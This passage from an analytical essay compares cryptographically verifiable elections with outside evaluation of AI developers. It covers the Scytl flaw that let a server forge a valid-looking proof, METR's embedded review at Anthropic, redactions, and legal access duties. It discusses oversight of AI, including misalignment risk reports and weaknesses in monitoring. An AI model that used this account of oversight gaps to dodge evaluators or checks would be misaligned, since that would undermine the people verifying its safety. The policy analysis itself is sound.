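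Ben Adida, one of the auditors, asked in *Takoma Park* (2009) why voters would trust the official website to do the mathematics correctly. He recomputed the codes and published his own list, which voters could check instead. Voters no longer had to rely on the city alone, but most still had to trust Adida or the other auditor.

Estonia has much more experience. In its local elections of October 2025, people cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, according to Valimised.ee (2025), the official election site. A voter can use a phone app to check that her vote reached the collection server run by RIA, the state's information systems authority. RIA's *I-voting* reports that nearly 10% of online voters made this check, the highest rate so far. That would be plenty to expose large-scale tampering between voters' computers and the server, but the app can't show that the server's votes entered the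 final count.

The checking app also has to be trustworthy. In a case before the Supreme Court of Estonia, the electoral committee defended its decision not to offer voting by phone. It argued that phone voting would make elections less transparent and credible because voters can't independently verify the integrity of a voting app from Google Play or the App Store.

### ElectionGuard's trials

The first public election with ElectionGuard took place in Fulton, Wisconsin, in February 2020. Benaloh and colleagues report that 398 people voted and that voters challenged the machine four times, a rate of about 1%. If the machine had wrongly encrypted 100 ballots, challenges at that rate would have missed all of them 37% of the time. Officials also counted the paper ballots by hand, and their total differed from the cryptographic total by one vote. A recount showed that somebody had put a ballot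 in the wrong pile, so the cryptographic total was right.

In November 2022, 111 voters in Preston, Idaho, chose to use ElectionGuard instead of the old ballot box. College Park, Maryland, then used it for all 962 people who voted in person in its 2023 city election. *ElectionGuard in College Park City Elections in 2023* (Quesenbery, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024) reports that 73% of the voters interviewed in Idaho said they planned to use their codes, compared with 43% in College Park. College Park's website recorded 52 successful look-ups by QR code and another 100 to 400 by hand. Because the website counted look-ups rather than people, the share of voters who checked is unknown, but it was probably well above Takoma Park's 4%.

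In a survey by Kropf and Mikkelsen (2024), in *ElectionGuard 2023 Trial in College Park, Maryland*, 13% of in-person voters said they had challenged the machine, but only four people then went to the website to see whether the machine had recorded their choices correctly. A challenge can't expose a machine that changes votes unless the voter checks the result, because only she knows what she chose. Quesenbery (2025), in *Innovation in elections*, says that voters could not really start and finish a challenge without help, and that the procedure created a risk of casting a ballot they didn't intend.

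### Whether voters can use it

In *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems*, Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues (2014) had volunteers try Scantegrity II, the internet-based Helios, and Prêt à Voter, which uses a paper ballot that the voter tears in two. The volunteers had trouble both voting and verifying their votes. They failed to cast a vote 42% of the time, according to a follow-up paper, *From Error to Error*.

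Scantegrity's designers, McBurnett, Carback and colleagues, argue in *Scantegrity Responds to Rice Study on Usability of the Scantegrity II* that the study lacked an appropriate control system, which makes it hard to say how many of the errors came from the cryptography. Real elections have gone more smoothly, partly because poll workers help. Most voters who commented in Takoma Park found voting easy, though quite a few didn't realise that they could check their votes. The laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how many people will fail to vote, but they correctly indicate that many will not manage to verify their votes.

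Better explanations may not solve this. Quesenbery's team at the Center for Civic Design, which wrote the voter materials for the ElectionGuard trials, found that the more it tried to explain the cryptography, "the worse people's understanding got". The team settled on a pocket guide with instructions for using the code and one sentence of explanation.

### Whether voters trust it more

In Kropf and Mikkelsen's survey, 49% of respondents said ElectionGuard had increased their confidence in the city's elections, and 36% said it had made no difference. That is encouraging, but the survey could not compare the same people before and after. The 230 respondents chose to take part, and 90% said they vote in every election they can. They had little distrust to overcome, since 91% of those who voted were very confident that their own vote had counted.

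Cryptography may also have contributed little to the increase. In exit interviews, voters most often praised a new screen that showed how the scanner had read their ballot. Many didn't distinguish between the scanner and ElectionGuard. A screen like that needs no encryption, and a rigged machine could display the right votes while recording the wrong ones. To find out what the proofs add, researchers would have to give some polling stations only the screen and others both the screen and the proofs.

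*End-to-End Verifiability in Real-World Elections*, Microsoft's report on the Idaho trial of ElectionGuard, reports that being able to check was enough to reassure some voters, whether or not they did so. Their confidence is reasonable if other people check. But a system that offered convincing codes and no real proof might reassure them equally well. One College Park respondent saw this problem and asked, "why do I trust the webpage even if I trust the math?"

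Specialists disagree about whether verifiable voting will increase public trust. For *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems* (February 2026), Haney, Dawkins and colleagues interviewed 33 people with long experience of elections. Some wanted voters to have direct evidence instead of officials' assurances. Others, including six of the nine cybersecurity experts, doubted that the technology would reassure anyone. "You can't create voter confidence with math," said one of them. Several thought that voters worry less about miscounted ballots than about ineligible people voting, which the cryptographic proofs don't address.

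The experts also worried that a small error might look like proof that the whole election was corrupt, because a failed check can show that a total is wrong without showing why or what the right total is. Paper ballots help because officials can recount them.

### A false proof in Switzerland

Swiss Post planned to offer the cantons an internet voting system from the Spanish company Scytl. In early 2019 it published the source code, as Swiss rules required, and invited hackers to attack the system. In March, the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced that the system's proofs could certify a false result.

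The system used several servers to shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody could trace a vote back to a voter. Each server had to prove that it had not changed or replaced any vote. These proofs relied on commitments of the form *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, where *m* is the hidden number, *r* is random, and *g* and *h* are public. If *h* equals *g*^*x*, the commitment is *g*^(*m* + *xr*), which binds the server to *m* only if the server doesn't know *x*.

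Suppose *x* is 5 and a server commits to *m* = 3 with *r* = 4. The exponent is 3 + 5 × 4 = 23. A server that knows *x* can later claim it committed to *m* = 8 with *r* = 3, because 8 + 5 × 3 is also 23. Scytl's code let a server generate *g* and *h* without showing that it didn't know *x*. A dishonest server could therefore replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

Nobody had yet used this version in a real vote, and an attacker would have needed control of a server. But Swiss Post said Scytl had known about the flaw since 2017 and had not fully corrected it. The Australian state of New South Wales was about to hold an election with related Scytl software, and its election officials confirmed that their software had the same flaw. The researchers soon found another problem that affected the system already in use in some Swiss cantons, and Swiss Post withdrew that system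 before the vote in May.

An ordinary voter could not have found the flaw, and neither could a checking program that followed the official rules, because the false proof satisfied those rules. Outside experts found it because they could read the code. The episode supports publishing the details of proof systems, but it also shows that only a few dozen people in the world may be able to check a system that "anyone can check."

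### The cryptographers' lost key

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research used Helios to hold an online election for its officers and three directors (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed so that no two trustees could secretly read the votes. After a month of voting, one trustee could not find his part. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identifies him as Moti Yung, a well-known cryptographer. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association had to hold the election again.

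The system kept the votes secret, as intended, and produced no false result. The designers had guarded against collusion in a way that made the system less reliable. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key. An election that needs all three keys fails about 6% of the time. Requiring any two keys lowers the failure rate to about 0.1%, but allows two trustees to conspire to read the votes. Turner, a journalist at DIGIT, reports that the association replaced Yung and adopted the two-of-three rule and clearer written procedures for the rerun. ElectionGuard already lets organisers set such a threshold.

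However, the guardians who held the keys in ElectionGuard's trials were not very independent. Benaloh and colleagues admit that the guardians essentially followed the organisers' instructions blindly, using equipment and software the organisers supplied.

### The German court's rule

In March 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of the voting machines deployed in the 2005 federal election was unconstitutional. About two million people had voted on the machines, which stored votes only electronically, and neither voters nor officials could check the count for themselves. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special expertise. It let the election stand because there was no evidence of errors.

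The ruling didn't ban all voting machines. The court suggested that a separate record, such as paper, could allow citizens to check the result. It rejected the argument that official testing and sealed storage were an adequate substitute for that check. A purely cryptographic election would probably fail this standard, because citizens without expertise can't tell whether the checking program they run is sound. College Park's approach might pass, because people could count the paper ballots even if they ignored the cryptography.

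Defenders of cryptographic voting reply that people rely on experts for most things. An interviewee in Haney and colleagues' study pointed out that passengers board aeroplanes without knowing what makes flying safe. They trust experts, friends who trust experts, and their own experience.

Haney and colleagues note that passengers at least know what an aeroplane does, whereas many voters don't know what a verification system does. Of 91 College Park respondents who said what they thought ElectionGuard did, 15 were wrong and 14 had no idea. Experience also helps voters less than it helps passengers, who find out whether the plane lands safely, because a false election result looks like a true one. The losing side in an election also has a reason to reject the experts, which passengers seldom have.

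The court's rule is therefore reasonable for elections, where paper gives citizens a workable alternative, but it would be too strict for many other public decisions. Nobody expects every citizen to be able to check a drug trial or the design of a nuclear reactor.

### Proofs about AI that most people can't follow

Voters' problems with checking matter less for AI, because a regulator can employ specialists. It can also choose its own sample of replies, as in the earlier example of 300 requests, without waiting for 5% of users to volunteer.

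Rival states can also use their own cryptographers and checking programs. They should insist that the code be published and that neither side be able to choose public numbers, like Scytl's *g* and *h*, to its advantage. Publishing the code won't prevent every flaw from being exploited, though. The researchers who studied the Swiss system announced what they found, but a state that found a similar flaw in a treaty's proof system could keep it secret and use it to cheat.

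States would also have to plan for lost keys. If they encrypted data with both sides' keys, as Harack and colleagues suggest, either side could stop the process by losing its key or pretending to. Leaving a spare key with a third party would reduce that risk, but both states would then have to trust the third party.

The public will have to rely on other people's checks. College Park's voters seem willing to do so. In Kropf and Mikkelsen's survey, 89% said it was important for independent organisations to be able to verify the results, while 68% said the same about voters testing the system themselves. For AI, such checks would be more convincing if they came from bodies with opposing interests, such as a developer's competitors and critics, just as rival parties watch an election count.

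A sceptical voter still has two advantages over a sceptical citizen reading an AI safety certificate. Officials can count paper ballots in front of her, and she knows how she voted, so she and thousands of others can each check that one input was recorded correctly. AI has no equivalent of a paper count, and nobody outside the company knows what a complete and honest record of the training data would contain.

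## Whether confidentiality is what keeps outsiders away from AI developers

Beers and Toner's claim that developers can no longer use secrecy as an excuse matters most if secrecy was the real reason for keeping outsiders away. The events of autumn 2026 partly test whether it was, because two leading developers promised to give evaluators access and then negotiated with them over the terms.

Scrutiny was limited before then. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

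### Six explanations for limited scrutiny

Even if a privacy tool were free, worked instantly, and revealed only the agreed answer, its effect would depend on why outsiders now see so little of what AI developers do.

| Main obstacle | What would happen if the tool existed |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets and security | Developers would quickly agree to most checks, and refuse only questions whose answers help rivals or attackers |
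| Fear of liability and embarrassment | Developers would still refuse, or ask to control the report, especially when they expected a bad result |
| Cost and delay | Checks would speed up where lawyers and security reviews cause the delay, but not where evaluators need months to study a model |
| Too few competent evaluators | Companies would still have to wait for an evaluator, though each evaluator could perhaps serve several companies at once |
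| Developers who choose and pay their assessors | There would be more assessments, but readers would have the same doubts about their independence |
| No legal duty | Willing developers would open up further, and unwilling ones would decline without giving a reason |

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* emphasizes privacy and security. But all six explanations could be true at once, and a company could have different reasons for different refusals. Since the tool is imaginary, two kinds of real cases can help: refusals where little was secret, and cases where a willing company still withheld something.

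A researcher who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account sees only what any customer can see. Even so, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, many companies block certain requests and limit what their models can do to keep researchers from finding safety problems. The motive may be less clear, because the same blocks also stop criminals who ask the same questions. Either way, these researchers need permission and legal protection, which encryption would not provide.

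Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Anthropic is unlikely to have declined in order to protect the model's weights, since an institute can test a model by querying it. Even close competitors don't seem to mind behavioural tests very much. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to examining each other's systems. The British case is better evidence that the institute had no power to require testing than that confidentiality kept it out.

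### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that every leading developer give a team of outsiders continuous access, much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He committed Anthropic to the plan whatever other companies did. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported, and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

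Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges adds that proposing METR as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That seems too harsh given what METR later published, but the point about authority stands, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

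Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would attack the models to find weaknesses and test their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars in such work over five years. It also admits that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

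Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a harsh report could strain two business relationships. Anthropic deserves some credit for describing the funding problem openly, but a privacy tool would not help solve it.

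Given the sums involved, lack of money is a poor explanation for limited access, at least at Anthropic. A shortage of skilled evaluators is more plausible, since the investment is meant to build capacity. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. If nobody knows how to measure a danger, giving evaluators access won't uncover it, whether or not encryption is used.

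On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that people working inside one company might take its secrets to another. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish. It kept a right to review and sign off reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, only to remove secret details, and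 that evaluators could say when the cuts were large. According to one contract that Reuters saw, the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, some developers have worked with evaluators without the control that others wanted.

The proposed safeguards have drawbacks. Employees may speak less frankly to an evaluator with a colleague listening. A ban on working at two laboratories would leave fewer of the already scarce evaluators for each one and make comparisons harder. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited text the models write while working out an answer. Separate teams that couldn't talk to each other would have struggled to produce that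 report.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, puts the team at six people and says that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company would therefore show such information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and conclusions. Its own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and Accenture doesn't obviously meet it.

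Privacy technology seems to have played no part in this. Access widened because of public promises, contracts, supervision and the right to redact. Google had already shown with AVERI that an enclave could protect a set of test questions, but an embedded evaluator also interviews staff and follows decisions as people make them. The autumn's events therefore count against the idea that a lack of better cryptography was keeping evaluators out.

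Developers' fears about confidentiality may have been sincere. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, someone probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses. An enclave or a remote query system could reduce the risk of a leak.

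### What METR could not publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time over that period. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

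METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Scores on Anthropic's version of a common capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

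A reader who wants to judge between 1.4 and 1.9 would want the rest of the evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible readings. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion, but outsiders have no way to check.

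This case is the best evidence that secrecy is an obstacle. Anthropic had agreed to the study, METR had the skill to do it, and Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely. Secrecy became an obstacle when METR wanted to show the public why it had reached those conclusions.

A comparison with METR's review two weeks earlier supports this reading. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms, which let Anthropic redact any part of it or veto it entirely. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. A company concerned mainly with its reputation would have been more tempted to cut that criticism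 than evidence of rapid progress, which investors might welcome. Anthropic instead left the criticism in and cut evidence of progress. This fits the secrecy explanation, because a rival can use details of how a laboratory has sped up its research but usually has no use for criticism of its safety case.

Two reviews are a small sample, and a veto might have looked worse than the criticism. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written, so the company had chosen the evidence before the review began. The report's internal version included examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, but the public version did not. Anthropic may have left them out to avoid embarrassment or to keep attackers from learning from them.

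METR has relied on unpublished material before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on an earlier review, for which METR had read five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Another difference between a public and a private report is harder to explain by secrecy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

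Trade secrecy can't easily explain the omission, because a rival would learn almost nothing about Anthropic's methods from an admission of uncertainty, and in November the company let METR publish a figure of about two. The wording mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. The omission may have been innocent, since "not yet" matched the company's best guess, but it took someone who had read both versions to point it out.

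On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused his request for the full report because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off".

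Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy of the material by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case against publishing it, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He also thought the company's reasoning strengthened fears that developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request separates the fear of publication from the fear of letting more people see the evidence. If Anthropic agreed to it, that would suggest publication had been the problem. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because every extra reader adds some risk. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of a leak would be about 6% with six evaluators and 19% after adding fifteen politicians and clerks. But the committee might reasonably ask why Anthropic trusts a private organisation of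 its own choosing more than it trusts elected representatives.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that evaluators' access produces useful results. METR's staff got evidence during eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but everyone else received mainly METR's judgment. Other people can rely on that judgment if they can inspect the reasons for it or trust the people who made it. Redaction removes many of the reasons, so they have to rely more on trust, and it matters more who pays the evaluator and who can dismiss it. This is an example of Trask and colleagues' recursive oversight problem, with METR as the intermediary that nobody else can check.

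### Legal duties and their exceptions

Most of this access depended on consent, but developers also have some legal duties. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and ask for access to source code, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets, so confidentiality mainly limits what they can pass on rather than what they can see.

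Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its chapter on safety agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they search and can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also lets them remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A company and an evaluator could therefore both cite it while disagreeing about whether two weeks of queries were enough.

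California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must say how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to invite any. They can redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the nature of the cuts and the reason for them. METR did something similar voluntarily in its table, but under the California law the developer describes its own redactions.

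Neither law gives independent researchers a right to request a developer's internal data, as Article 40 does for data held by large platforms. The Commission could send in experts it chooses, who would be closer to the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison than anything the companies have offered. But it has had these powers for only four months, and its experts would probably have to leave commercially valuable details out of any public report, as METR did.

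AI companies have become less open since 2024 by at least one measure. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. The index changed its criteria and its list of companies before the last round, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95 in that round, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, though IBM has less to lose by doing so because it isn't competing to build the most capable model.

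Privacy technology improved over the same period, so a lack of tools can't explain the fall in disclosure. The growing value of the secrets might explain it, and so might the absence of any penalty for disclosing less.

### Which refusals a privacy tool could have answered

A privacy tool would have helped most with the fear that evaluators would take data with them. Much of METR's work was analysing scores, staffing figures and records of AI use. METR could have sent code to Anthropic's servers and received only approved results, as the researchers did with Dailymotion. Anthropic would then have had less reason to worry about METR's security. But people would still have had to listen to the interviews and read the internal documents, and they could have taken what they remembered to other jobs.

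Some of the evidence could also have reached the public as a zero-knowledge proof. If the scores of unreleased models were secret, for example, Anthropic could commit cryptographically to all its scores and publish a proof that an agreed formula, applied to them, gives an acceleration of 1.9. Readers could then confirm that METR had done the calculation correctly without seeing any scores, but they would still have to trust METR that the scores were genuine and complete. Critics would also want to try other formulas, since reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, but enough exact answers would eventually reveal the scores. This method also couldn't settle how to interpret an ambiguous document.

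If the public mainly wants to know how fast the whole industry is moving, developers could use the method from the Boston wage study to publish their average acceleration. If they entered honest figures, the average would help a government decide whether to worry about the pace of AI, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

Contracts could settle some disputes over publication. A company with the right to approve an entire report can remove embarrassing sentences as well as secret ones. Limiting this right to categories of secrets that both sides list in advance would protect the company almost as well. An outside arbitrator could read the disputed passages and decide whether they fell into those categories. The older right of veto was worse than redaction because readers may never learn that a suppressed review existed. If a fifth of reviews were critical and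 the company vetoed half of those, only about 11% of the published reviews would be critical.

Cryptography would do little for the researchers whose requests companies block, or for the British institute that Anthropic turned down. They need legal protection and, in some cases, the power to insist on access. Cryptography would not make Accenture independent either. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least 200 million dollars a year. If that money went into a fund that somebody else controlled, it could pay for evaluators whom the company hadn't chosen and couldn't dismiss. Training more evaluators would also take money and time, regardless of privacy technology.

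Secrecy therefore explains the redactions in METR's November report better than it explains the earlier lack of access. The autumn's events suggest that access depended more on developers' willingness than on secrecy, and hardly anyone could compel them to grant it. This conclusion rests mostly on one company, which was unusually willing to let evaluators in. Companies that have invited nobody may have different reasons, and there is less evidence about them because they haven't had to explain themselves.

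A legal duty would help reveal those reasons. Suppose the Commission ordered an evaluation and let the company choose between handing over its code and running the tests in an enclave both sides had inspected. A company that cared only about its secrets should accept the enclave. If it rejected both, it would have to name a flaw in the enclave or admit that it objected to the evaluation itself.
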